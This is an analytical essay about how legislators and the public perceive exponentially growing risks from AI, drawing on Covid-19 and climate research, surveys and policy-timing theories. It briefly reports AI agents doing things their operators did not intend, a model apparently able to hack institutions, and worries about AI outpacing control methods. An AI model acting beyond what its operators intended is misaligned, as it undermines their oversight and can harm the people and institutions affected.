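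For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Just under 2% replied (129 offices in 44 states). The sample resembled state legislators as a whole, apart from having slightly more Republicans, but people who answer an email about AI policy are probably unusually interested in it. From this survey and four case studies, the researchers conclude that both parties at first supported regulating AI. Neither party had a settled position yet, and both deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts.

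Many of the early state bills dealt with governments' own use of AI, and others with matters such as insurance pricing and automated vehicles. These bills seem to respond to what AI was already doing, but they are weak evidence of what legislators expected from it, because legislators usually regulate existing uses whatever they expect later. Jacobson and colleagues also found that the parties agreed less once AI became attached to issues that already divided them. A legislator's view of an AI bill may therefore depend more on the issue it resembles than on how capable AI is.

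YouGov interviewed 108 British members of parliament (MPs) in May 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to deal with AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 points. The results are also old, since the 2024 election replaced about half of the House of Commons.

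More recent surveys of congressional staff measured their views on legislation rather than on AI's dangers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026, 11% of senior aides thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. In an earlier edition, probably from 2024, 13% expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year. The questions differ, but aides seem to have been about equally doubtful both times, although AI had become far more capable. Even aides who were very worried about AI could have doubted that Congress would act. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57% of aides wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, but this doesn't show how worried they were either.

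### ChatGPT and Mythos

In May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing an imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. This demonstrated what AI could already do, but it is better evidence of what Blumenthal thought would persuade his colleagues than of what had persuaded him. Ian Hogarth, who became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce a month later, argued from the trend, saying that AI safety had lacked resources "even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

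Policymakers reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 for several kinds of reasons. Anthropic had limited the model to selected customers because it appeared able to hack into banks, companies and government agencies. On 16 April, a subcommittee of the House of Representatives discussed AI with executives and academics, and many members said the news worried them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes the issues eight of them raised.

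| Member | Subject | Present or future |
|---|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat) | Federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data | Present |
| William Timmons (Republican) | AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness | Present |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and the climate | Mostly present |
| Eric Burlison (Republican) | Factory automation, which he admired | Present |
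| John McGuire (Republican) | AI refusing, on moral grounds, to let the military use lethal force | Unclear |
| Dave Min (Democrat) | Effects that voters will feel "very soon" | Future |
| Maxwell Frost (Democrat) | Disaster in ten years if Congress does not act | Future |
| Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race could end in "our own destruction" | Future |

Three of the eight, from both parties, looked ahead. None of their quoted remarks included a growth rate or an estimate of what AI would be able to do by a given date. They seem to have been imagining possible outcomes, like the truck driver who pictured self-driving trucks, rather than extending a trend. But these remarks come from one meeting, and a journalist chose which to quote.

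Mythos is also a poor test of the three accounts because it had a new ability, it suggested that progress was fast, and its developer, Anthropic, had called it too dangerous to release widely. Most members of Congress presumably never saw it hack anything and relied on what Anthropic told them, so they were reacting to a prominent company's statement as much as to a demonstration.

Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley reacted to the state of AI with "It's here" and called for legislation. Hawley had been proposing AI laws since 2023, so although he sounds convinced by present capability, Mythos may have given him a new argument for a view he already held.

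### A change of tone in Britain

The British government's change of tone during 2026 is better documented. In January, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, began a written parliamentary answer by saying that the government was optimistic about AI. He added that AI's capabilities were increasing and that advanced AI could create serious security risks. Later that month, the government appears to have replied in a House of Lords exchange that whether superintelligence was achievable was a matter of debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). By December, Narayan was suggesting that he was worried about human extinction, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026).

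*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to parliament on 7 September, gave both a trend and a series of incidents as reasons for concern. The trend came from tests by the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies advanced AI. The length of hacking and other cybersecurity tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown roughly fivefold a year, and the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Schonger and Sele's experiment suggests that a doubling time was a good way to describe this growth to MPs, since people underestimate growth less when they hear it described that way.

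Narayan then described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had done things their operators did not intend, including one in the institute's own tests. He argued that existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. He worried more that capabilities might advance faster than the techniques for controlling AI. He was using the incidents as evidence about the future, as the trajectory account predicts. But the institute had published its trend in May, and the statement came only after the incidents, which suggests that the trend alone had not seemed urgent enough to prompt a statement.

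On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he described progress as much faster than anyone had expected. This is close to what the trajectory account predicts, because the danger lay in the future and the unexpected speed of progress had increased the worry. The simplest version of the present-level account doesn't fit, because AI had not yet shown the ability that worried Burnham most.

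Events and cues could explain the timing, however. The week before, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI. Two days before the meeting, he had asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how concerned they were about the pace of progress. The AI Security Institute's (2026) briefing letter to him is dated the following day. All of this happened within about a week, so outsiders can't tell which part mattered most, and Burnham may not know either.

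Burnham responded to the attack by ordering an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. In response to the forecast about self-improving AI, he announced a Cabinet committee and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The attack was at home and gave him something to fix immediately, whereas the forecast concerned systems that companies mostly build abroad.

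Some of the change may have had nothing to do with evidence about AI. Britain changed prime ministers between January and September, and new leaders bring new priorities. Politicians also choose reasons they expect to persuade others, and an attack on a government department is easier to explain than a doubling time. Their speeches may overstate how much incidents influenced them.

### Who tells governments about the trend

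The AI Security Institute tests AI systems and reports on trends in their abilities. It has found that recent open models, which anyone can download, are about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that acted only on demonstrated capability could still use this figure. Once a closed model showed a dangerous ability, officials would know roughly how many months they had before criminals could download a model that matched it.

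The institute also tells ministers about safeguards, which a capability trend doesn't measure. In its letter to Burnham, it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That gives a reason for concern to anyone who accepts the five-month doubling time but stays calm because they believe safeguards will keep up with AI.

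British ministers do receive trend information, since Narayan quoted it in parliament and Burnham had the institute's letter published. It is harder to show that the information changes their decisions. A week after Narayan's statement, the government rejected a request from more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords to support a ban on superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers could have believed the trend and still thought a ban was the wrong response. The institute's position is also delicate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as Britain's way of keeping in touch with American and Chinese progress as calls for regulation grow.

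AI companies are another major source of information. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza counted at least 314 meetings about AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry participants outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Companies know more than anyone about their next models, but they have a financial interest in how ministers respond.

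Campaigners can persuade legislators without any demonstration or incident. ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed its statement, which mentions the risk of extinction and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. About 48.5% of those who met its staff and had not previously supported the campaign later signed. Members of the public also sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced only five to ten signatures.

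This is some evidence that a briefing about the future can change what politicians are willing to support in public. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who decline, and there was no comparison group. The statement also begins by citing Nobel Prize winners and company leaders, so signatories may have trusted these people rather than judged the forecast for themselves. And lgonza belongs to a community that works with ControlAI, as the post discloses.

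Campaigners also help MPs prepare speeches. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 said that AI was developing at an unprecedented pace, and thanked an author and two people from the campaign group PauseAI for help with preparation. An MP who mentions the trend may therefore be repeating an argument that someone else supplied.

Expert forecasts can lose precision in parliamentary debate. In a House of Lords debate reproduced by lovkush in *A pause on superintelligent AI*, a speaker said that most AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence could cause an outcome as bad as extinction. In the large survey from that year, the median researcher gave 5% when asked about extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI in general. The speaker may have had a differently worded question in mind, but listeners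 could not tell how much the wording mattered.

### Do politicians share the public's biases?

Experience in politics doesn't seem to protect people from common errors of judgment. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined than the citizens to continue with a failing project because of what it had already cost, and more attached to whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo. The risks they would take also depended strongly on whether a problem was framed in terms of gains or losses.

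A preference for the status quo could delay action on AI even among politicians who accept the trend. The experiments did not test for exponential growth bias, so they can't show whether politicians project a trend better than other people. General education made no difference to that bias in Levy and Tasoff's sample, which is a reason to doubt that politicians are free of it. Politicians can, however, ask advisers to do the calculation.

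Politicians also misjudge what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that American state politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were. The researchers suggest this is because conservative voters contact politicians more often. If the same happens with AI, legislators' impressions of public worry will depend heavily on who writes to them. Legislators could overestimate that worry as well as underestimate it, since even the forecasters in Epoch AI's review, who followed AI closely, expected public concern to rise more than it did.

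Correcting such errors can affect votes. In an experiment in New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson (2011) sent randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll of their own constituents about a spending proposal. Those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion than those who had not received the results. A similar experiment on AI could compare the votes of three groups of legislators: one sent a local poll, one sent the AI Security Institute's trend, and one sent both.

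## How people judged two other growing risks: Covid-19 and climate change

Covid-19 and climate change show how people judge growing dangers that are easier to measure than AI. In March 2020, infections in the United States doubled about every three days, and many governments closed schools and shops within weeks. Scientists have projected global warming for decades, but governments have responded slowly. Researchers have studied how well people perceive each trend and whether perceiving it changes their opinions.

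### Three experiments in March 2020

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans, run in the second half of that month. In the first, participants guessed the total number of American cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%.

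Conservatives made both errors more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus, but the experiment did not test where people's beliefs came from.

In the second experiment, some participants first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that American cases were doubling every three days. They then described the curve more accurately than a control group and supported social distancing more (p = 0.019, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the text had no effect). It is hard to tell why, because the text both corrected a common mistake and gave participants an alarming fact that the control group did not see.

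The third experiment avoids this problem. All participants read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days later. Fifteen days contain five doublings, so the number would multiply by 32. One group had to forecast the number for every third day, while the other forecast only the final number. The step-by-step group's final forecasts were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). A further analysis suggested the higher forecasts explained the greater support.

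This is better evidence for the trajectory account than any of the experiments on AI. Both groups had the same information about the present and the same growth rate, and differed only in how they worked out what would follow. By contrast, Menon and Zhang's forecasts about AI and jobs hardly changed what people expected. Still, p-values of about 0.02 are not strong evidence, so it matters whether other researchers get the same result.

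### A partial replication

In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third experiment in November 2020 with 124 political science students in Germany. The students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number for 9 April. One group also read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the steps. That group's estimates were on average 142% higher than the other group's.

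The effect on policy support was less clear. The group that received help was more favourable to limits on social contact, but did not differ significantly on closing restaurants, requiring masks or teaching partly online. With four policies tested, one difference could arise by chance. If the help had no effect and the four answers were independent, at least one difference as strong as the one on social contact would appear about 14% of the time by one of the two statistical tests Jäckle and Ettensperger used, and about 5% of the time by the other. However, all four differences went in the expected direction, and the sample was too small to detect modest effects.

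Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10% to 15% of participants had misread the questions or answered at random. Careless answers push the average up, because a guess can be millions too high but can't be below zero. The 173% figure may therefore be inaccurate, though the German students, whose answers looked more careful, showed an effect of similar size.

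Other evidence is scarce. By February 2022, the systematic review described in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* had included only 11 experimental studies.

The German experiment also shows that a correct calculation can be a bad forecast. Five doublings from 50,000 give 1.6 million cases by 9 April. But a week after that date, the United States had recorded about 184 cases per 100,000 people, or roughly 600,000 in total, according to figures in Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*. The total grew by 71% in the second half of April, a doubling time of about 19 days. The experiment would have classed a student who guessed 600,000 as biased, even though that guess was closer to the actual total than 1.6 million was.

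Growth in Covid-19 cases slowed partly because people stayed at home. A forecast can turn out wrong because people acted on it, and the same could happen with AI if alarming forecasts lead companies or governments to slow development. It would then be unfair to judge forecasters who extrapolated from the trend by whether their forecasts came true.

### Cases avoided or time gained

People may support a restriction more readily if they understand how much it achieves, but most people badly underestimate the benefit when it is expressed as a number of cases prevented. Schonger and Sele (2020) tested this in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, the Swiss experiment that also compared growth rates with doubling times. They asked 459 students about an imaginary country with 974 infections, where measures such as hand-washing and distancing would make cases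 double every eight days instead of every three. Some students estimated how many infections the measures would prevent in 30 days, and others how much longer the country would take to reach a million infections.

| What students estimated | Correct answer | Median with growth rates | Median with doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained before a million cases | about 50 | 60 | 50 |

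When students were given doubling times, their median estimate of cases avoided was still too low by a factor of 12, but their median estimate of time gained was exactly right. Schonger and Sele did not measure whether students who understood the benefit of the measures supported them more.

The same rewording is possible for AI. Suppose a policy lengthened the doubling time of time horizons from seven months to fourteen. After 35 months, horizons would have grown about sixfold instead of 32-fold. In terms of time, the policy would give society another 35 months before AI reached the 32-fold level. The Swiss results suggest that more people would understand the second description.

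However, asking people for a date does not guarantee a good forecast. In the LEAP survey, the public expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks later than even straight-line growth implied. The Swiss students had been told to take the growth rate as given, while the LEAP respondents were free to doubt that progress would continue.

### Does understanding growth make people more careful?

Outside experiments, the link between understanding growth and taking precautions is weak. Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 334 people in 43 countries in March 2020. Participants saw three weekly case totals from an unnamed country and earned money for accurately predicting the next two. The median participant underestimated growth in the first predicted week by 42% on a logarithmic scale (θ = 0.42). People who underestimated growth more were less likely to stay at home and avoid gatherings, and more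 satisfied with their government's response. They were also more likely to wear masks, perhaps because they went out more.

This correlation doesn't show that the bias caused the behaviour. People in countries with more than a thousand cases underestimated growth more than people in countries with fewer than a hundred, so living through exponential growth doesn't necessarily teach people to recognise it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people in the worst-hit countries had grown tired of being cautious. If experience doesn't correct the error in a pandemic, there is little reason to expect years of watching AI improve to correct it.

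Podkul and colleagues found even less connection between understanding and behaviour. In April and May 2020, they asked 991 people in Chile, 1,500 in China, 775 in Italy and 3,614 in the United States how long a flu would take to infect a city of a million if each infected person infected two more a day. In each country, between 13% and 22% chose three weeks, the answer the researchers counted as correct. In Chile and Italy, people who chose this answer were no more willing than others to wear masks, avoid crowds, keep children at home or avoid hospitals. In China, they were less willing to do these things than people who chose two months.

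The question is flawed. Three weeks is right if each person infects two others and then stops. If everyone keeps infecting two people a day, as the wording suggests, the total triples daily and passes a million in 13 days, so the best answer is two weeks. But people who chose two weeks were not consistently more careful either.

Fear predicted precautions better in two of the three countries. Italians who felt more horrified by Covid-19 than the median respondent were 11 percentage points more willing to wear a mask, and 6 to 9 points more willing to take the other precautions. In China, horrified people were more willing to take three of the four precautions, while in Chile fear made no clear difference. Podkul and colleagues conclude that health campaigns should appeal to emotion rather than explain growth rates. Their surveys can't establish that, since people who already take a disease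 seriously may be both more frightened and more careful.

The American survey asked about policy, while the others asked about people's own behaviour, and its results were different. Americans who chose three weeks were nearly 20 points more likely than those who chose a year to fear that the government would lift restrictions too quickly. Together with the experiments, this suggests that understanding growth affects what people want from governments more than what they do themselves. For AI, policy support matters more than individual behaviour, because one person can do little to stay safe from a dangerous system that someone else has built.

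### What a week's delay costs

Cases that double every three days multiply by 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week. The table applies this growth rate to the Swiss students' imaginary country.

| When the measures start | Cases at that time | Cases on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 974 | 13,000 |
| Day 7 | 4,900 | 36,000 |
| Day 14 | 24,700 | 99,000 |
| Never | | 997,000 |

Waiting a week nearly triples the number of cases on day 30. If the measures stopped growth completely instead of slowing it, waiting a week would multiply the number by five.

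Small numbers can therefore be falsely reassuring. *Microbial Primer* illustrates this with a drop of water in an Olympic swimming pool. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows after six minutes but is only about 1.5% full after five.

AI's time horizons take longer to multiply by five. The increase takes about 16 months if they double every seven months, and about seven months if they double every 89 days, as METR estimated for models since 2024. Governments therefore have more time to respond than they had in 2020, provided that they notice the growth and that the danger grows no faster than the time horizon.

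### Risks people experience and risks they read about

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so warming depends on the total that people have emitted. At constant emissions, each year of delay adds roughly the same amount of warming. Climate change does not grow exponentially, and people don't need to understand compounding to see where it leads. If exponential growth bias were the main reason people respond slowly to growing dangers, they should have responded faster to climate change.

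The psychologist Elke Weber gives another reason in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argues that people take precautions when they are worried, and that recent personal experience strongly influences how they judge a risk. Most people know about climate change from descriptions, such as projections and averages, which they can understand without feeling alarmed. Weber suggests showing people concrete future consequences for places they live in or care about. She also warns that worrying more about the climate could make people worry less about other serious risks, and that worry may not be enough to make them act.

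Dutt and Gonzalez compared the two ways of learning in an experiment on climate risks. Participants who read a description of the risk made more risky choices when the consequences came later or cost less. When participants learned through experience, neither timing nor cost affected their choices. In Menon and Zhang's study, which also used descriptions, the date hardly mattered, perhaps because participants doubted it.

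AI forecasts are descriptions in Weber's sense. Her argument would explain why a paragraph about 2030 has little effect, and why videos of a model doing the viewer's own job had more. But while people usually experience climate change through a heatwave or a flood, their experience of AI is usually getting help with something like an email. That is often pleasant, as it seems to have been for the British participants who used ChatGPT.

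### Warm days and lasting opinions

In *Local Warming*, Li, Johnson and Zaval (2011) found that personal experience of unusual weather changes what people think about the climate in the short run. They asked people in the United States and Australia whether the day was warmer or colder than usual. Those who thought it was warmer believed more in global warming and were more concerned about it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some People's Climate Beliefs Shift With Weather*, the three studies covered about 1,200 people, and the perceived temperature had nearly two-thirds as much influence on belief as political affiliation. In one study, participants earned $8 and could give some of it to a climate charity. Those who thought the day was warm gave about $2 on average, compared with 48 cents among those who thought it was cool.

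People who believe in global warming may be more likely to call a day warm, which would produce the same pattern. However, participants judged the temperature correctly about three-quarters of the time, and the researchers used a statistical method to rule out some alternative explanations.

*How warm days increase belief in global warming* (2014) reports five further studies of why this happens. The long-term climate is hard to judge, so people use today's temperature as a substitute. A warm day also makes them overestimate how often such days occurred in the past. People may judge AI similarly if they think of a chatbot's last answer when asked about AI's future. In both cases, they use evidence about the present to answer a question about a trend, as the present-level account predicts.

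These effects probably don't add up to a lasting change. If warm days raise belief in climate change and cold days lower it, the two roughly cancel out over a year, and the slow rise in average temperature adds very little.

Research over longer periods is consistent with this. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather on opinion. A later review, *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021), concluded that extreme weather had not consistently changed opinions or behaviour. Howe notes that it may reinforce the views of people who are already worried, while unconcerned people misperceive it or attribute it to something else.

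Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people. *Experiencing Climate Change* (Gärtner and Schoen, 2021) combined records from 514 weather stations with repeated interviews of up to 18,010 German voters from 2016 to 2019. Living through unusual or extreme local weather did not make these voters more aware of climate change as a political problem.

People notice extreme weather, even when it doesn't change their beliefs about the climate. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* analysed 1,605 people's answers about the weather in 2022. Those who had experienced more record-hot days rated the year's daytime heat as more severe compared with earlier years, but they were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change. The effect on perceived heat was small, at less than a tenth of a point on a five-point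 scale for ten record-hot days.

Americans seem to have reacted similarly to the break-in at Hugging Face, since later polls showed at most a small rise in concern. People can accept that an event happened and still see no reason to change their view of the trend behind it.

### How quickly people stop noticing

People also get used to gradual change. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly this happens, using 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted weather posts by county and week, and compared places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. People posted more about the weather when it was unusually cold in a cold season or unusually hot in a hot one. But after about five years of repeated unusual temperatures,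 people commented on them no more than on ordinary weather.

The results suggest that people take the weather of two to eight years ago as normal, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years. If a region warms by 0.4°C a decade and its residents compare each year with five years earlier, each year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 50 years have made the region 2°C warmer. Moore and colleagues applied their estimates to high-emissions climate projections and found that a typical year would seem only slightly warm throughout this century. About a quarter of years would seem cool.

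People stopped being surprised by unusual temperatures and stopped mentioning them, but the temperatures still made them unhappy. Moore and colleagues analysed the mood of Twitter posts that had nothing to do with the weather. Mood was still worse at extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, so people had not adapted. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and posts about the heat show what people notice more than what they believe about climate change.

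Getting used to AI could help explain why American concern has stayed flat since 2023. If people compare today's AI with that of two years ago, and time horizons double every seven months, AI will always seem about eleven times as capable as normal, and so equally surprising, even as the absolute difference grows enormously. However, no study has measured what people treat as normal for AI, and the Americans who told Quinnipiac that it was outpacing their expectations do not seem to have got used to it. If the parallel with temperature holds, people may talk less about AI's progress while remaining just as uneasy, so measuring their worry by how much they talk would underestimate it.

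### How AI differs

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* repeats the philosopher Will MacAskill's analogy between AI and the Covid-19 pandemic. In early 2020, some news reports said it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. People who looked at the growth rate correctly expected the virus to spread around the world. The essay concedes that continued exponential growth is less certain for AI than it was for Covid-19, and the two cases also differ in other ways.

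| | Covid-19 in early 2020 | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit | Confirmed cases | Degrees of warming | None, though time horizons are widely used |
| Time before a forecast can be checked | Days or weeks | Decades | Months for test scores, longer for effects on society |
| Visible harm | Illness and death | Heat, floods and fires, which also have other causes | Mistakes, job cuts and break-ins, but no catastrophe |
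| Personal experience | Illness nearby, disrupted daily life | Local weather | Mostly using helpful products |
| Benefits mixed with the danger | None from the virus | From burning fuel, not from the warming | From the same abilities that cause the danger |
| Habituation | Possible fatigue within weeks | About five years | Not yet measured |

Researchers are less able to correct how people judge AI's growth because it has no agreed unit. Lammers and colleagues could help people calculate the number of Covid-19 cases, which almost everyone understood, but someone who learns that AI's time horizon will reach a month may not know what that means for their safety. People also get less useful feedback on AI forecasts. In 2020, people who doubted a forecast could compare it with the case count two weeks later, whereas METR's tests had become unreliable for the most capable models by May 2026.

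The most important difference between AI and Covid-19 is probably that AI has benefits as well as dangers. No one wanted more infections, so anyone who came to expect more of them had a reason to support restrictions. But people who come to expect more capable AI may look forward to it, as the optimists in the Swedish survey did. Correcting people's view of AI's growth could therefore raise both hope and fear, and might increase support for regulation only slightly or even reduce it.

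A researcher could test this by repeating the third Covid-19 experiment with AI's time horizons. If working step by step raised people's forecasts but not their worry, the difference would come from what they think capable AI would do rather than from how they see its growth. Asking about hope as well would show whether hope and worry rise together.

### Weeks or decades

Opinion and policy on Covid-19 changed within weeks. Known infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 in March 2020. Toward the end of the month, only one in four Americans opposed distancing measures. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Americans disagree on how risky the coronavirus is*, people's estimates of their own risk rose from day to day, although nearly a quarter still thought they had almost no chance of catching the virus in the next three months. Switzerland had closed its schools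 and all non-essential shops by 25 March.

This speed is weak evidence that people judged the risk by the trend. When cases double every three days, they grow a hundredfold in 20 days. Someone who waits until the harm is obvious will be only about three weeks behind someone who extrapolates from the first cases, so both soon want the same policies. A delay of that length did a lot of harm in 2020, but the two ways of judging are hard to tell apart in a history of the pandemic.

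With climate change, judgments based on current conditions and judgments based on projections can differ for decades. Projections gave people reason to want action long before the warming became noticeable, while someone who relies on the weather may still not see anything unusual. AI falls between Covid-19 and climate change in how long this difference can last. If AI's time horizons double every seven months, they grow a hundredfold in almost four years. At the rate METR has measured since 2024, that takes less than two years. People who wait until AI's dangers are visible could be behind by about that long.

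## When laws on AI become politically possible

If governments wait until AI's dangers are visible, the time it takes to pass a law delays their response further. Political scientists have tried to explain why a law that could not pass for years suddenly can. Their best-known theories predate modern AI, but they suggest when governments will act on a forecast and when they will wait for a demonstration or a disaster.

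### Four theories of timing

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments could change it easily, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Someone who judges AI by where its capability is heading hopes to avoid the dilemma by forecasting the harm. Collingridge doubted that such forecasts would be good enough, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct later.

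John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why proposals can lie unused for years and then pass quickly. Kingdon thought three things develop largely independently: the problems officials take seriously, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political situation, including elections and the public mood. When all three favour the same law, a policy window opens, usually for a short time, so campaigners need a finished proposal beforehand.

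Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can make new laws politically possible. A focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or potentially harmful, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. In March 1989, for example, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on a law about oil spills, but passed one 17 months after the accident. Birkland argued that such events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them.

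In the issue-attention cycle that Anthony Downs described in 1972, experts worry about a problem before the public does. Then an event alarms people, and they feel confident that society can solve the problem. Their interest declines once they realise what they would have to give up to solve it, and another issue takes its place. But laws and agencies created during the alarm often survive and continue to have effects after public attention has moved on.

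Under these theories, the date of a law is weak evidence of how any one legislator judges risk. A senator may have worried for years about where AI capability was heading but been unable to pass anything until an event persuaded colleagues. Laws could therefore come soon after events even if most of the people who wrote them were thinking about future systems.

### Majority support and salience

Before the break-in at Hugging Face, most Americans wanted binding rules for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. When the alternative to standards was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% still chose standards. Republicans favoured standards almost as much as Democrats did.

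The exact shares are uncertain because the respondents came from opt-in panels and the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, goals few people would vote against. But between 59% and 78% supported oversight across eight differently worded questions, so wording is unlikely to explain the majority. Lack of public support therefore does not explain why Congress failed to pass a law.

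A better explanation is that few voters see AI as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They argue that when few voters care strongly about an issue, officials and organised interests decide the outcome. A politician loses few votes by ignoring a proposal that voters support but don't care much about, while the companies it would regulate are certain to notice if the politician backs it.

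AI had become much more salient to American voters by the elections of 3 November 2026. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Naming an issue in a question makes it seem more important, and voters can call several issues major. The result is still striking, because hardly anyone had named AI as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

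The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and the two may call for different laws. Someone who votes against a data centre because it is noisy and could raise electricity bills hasn't asked the government to test advanced models. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) argues that data centres give people a visible place to challenge the power of technology companies. If so, opposition to data centres partly expresses wider concerns about AI.

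The AI Policy Institute's poll supports this to some extent. In the poll, 57% preferred banning data centres from their area to allowing one whose AI faced no special rules. The share fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, security standards and job protections. Rules about AI made data centres more acceptable, though the job protections may account for much of the drop.

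### What two years of lawmaking costs

Suppose a government starts work on a law when AI reaches capability level C, and its rules take L months to apply. If capability has a doubling time of d months, then

capability when the rules apply = C × 2^(L/d)

If L is 24 months, capability grows about 11-fold when it doubles every seven months and 64-fold when it doubles every four. The table includes delays from actual laws on advanced AI in California, New York and the European Union.

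| Delay | Example | Growth if d is 7 months | Growth if d is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's SB 53, from signature to start | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | New York's RAISE Act, from signature to start | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | California, from its first bill on advanced AI to the start of SB 53 (about 23 months) | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 32 months | EU, from ChatGPT's release to the start of rules for general-purpose models | 24-fold | 256-fold |

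The same formula shows how early a government must start. Suppose it wants rules in force when AI's time horizon reaches a month of human work, or about 167 hours. With a 24-month delay, it must start when the horizon is at 15.5 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, or at 2.6 hours if it doubles every four. The best models passed 2.6 hours in late 2025. A legislator judging AI by what it could already do would then have seen programs that could do an afternoon's work.

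Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate the risk of waiting. A person as biased as the median respondent to Meikle's 20-year bank question would expect AI to improve threefold during a 24-month delay instead of 11-fold, and might think a better law is worth two years of hearings.

### What the calculation leaves out

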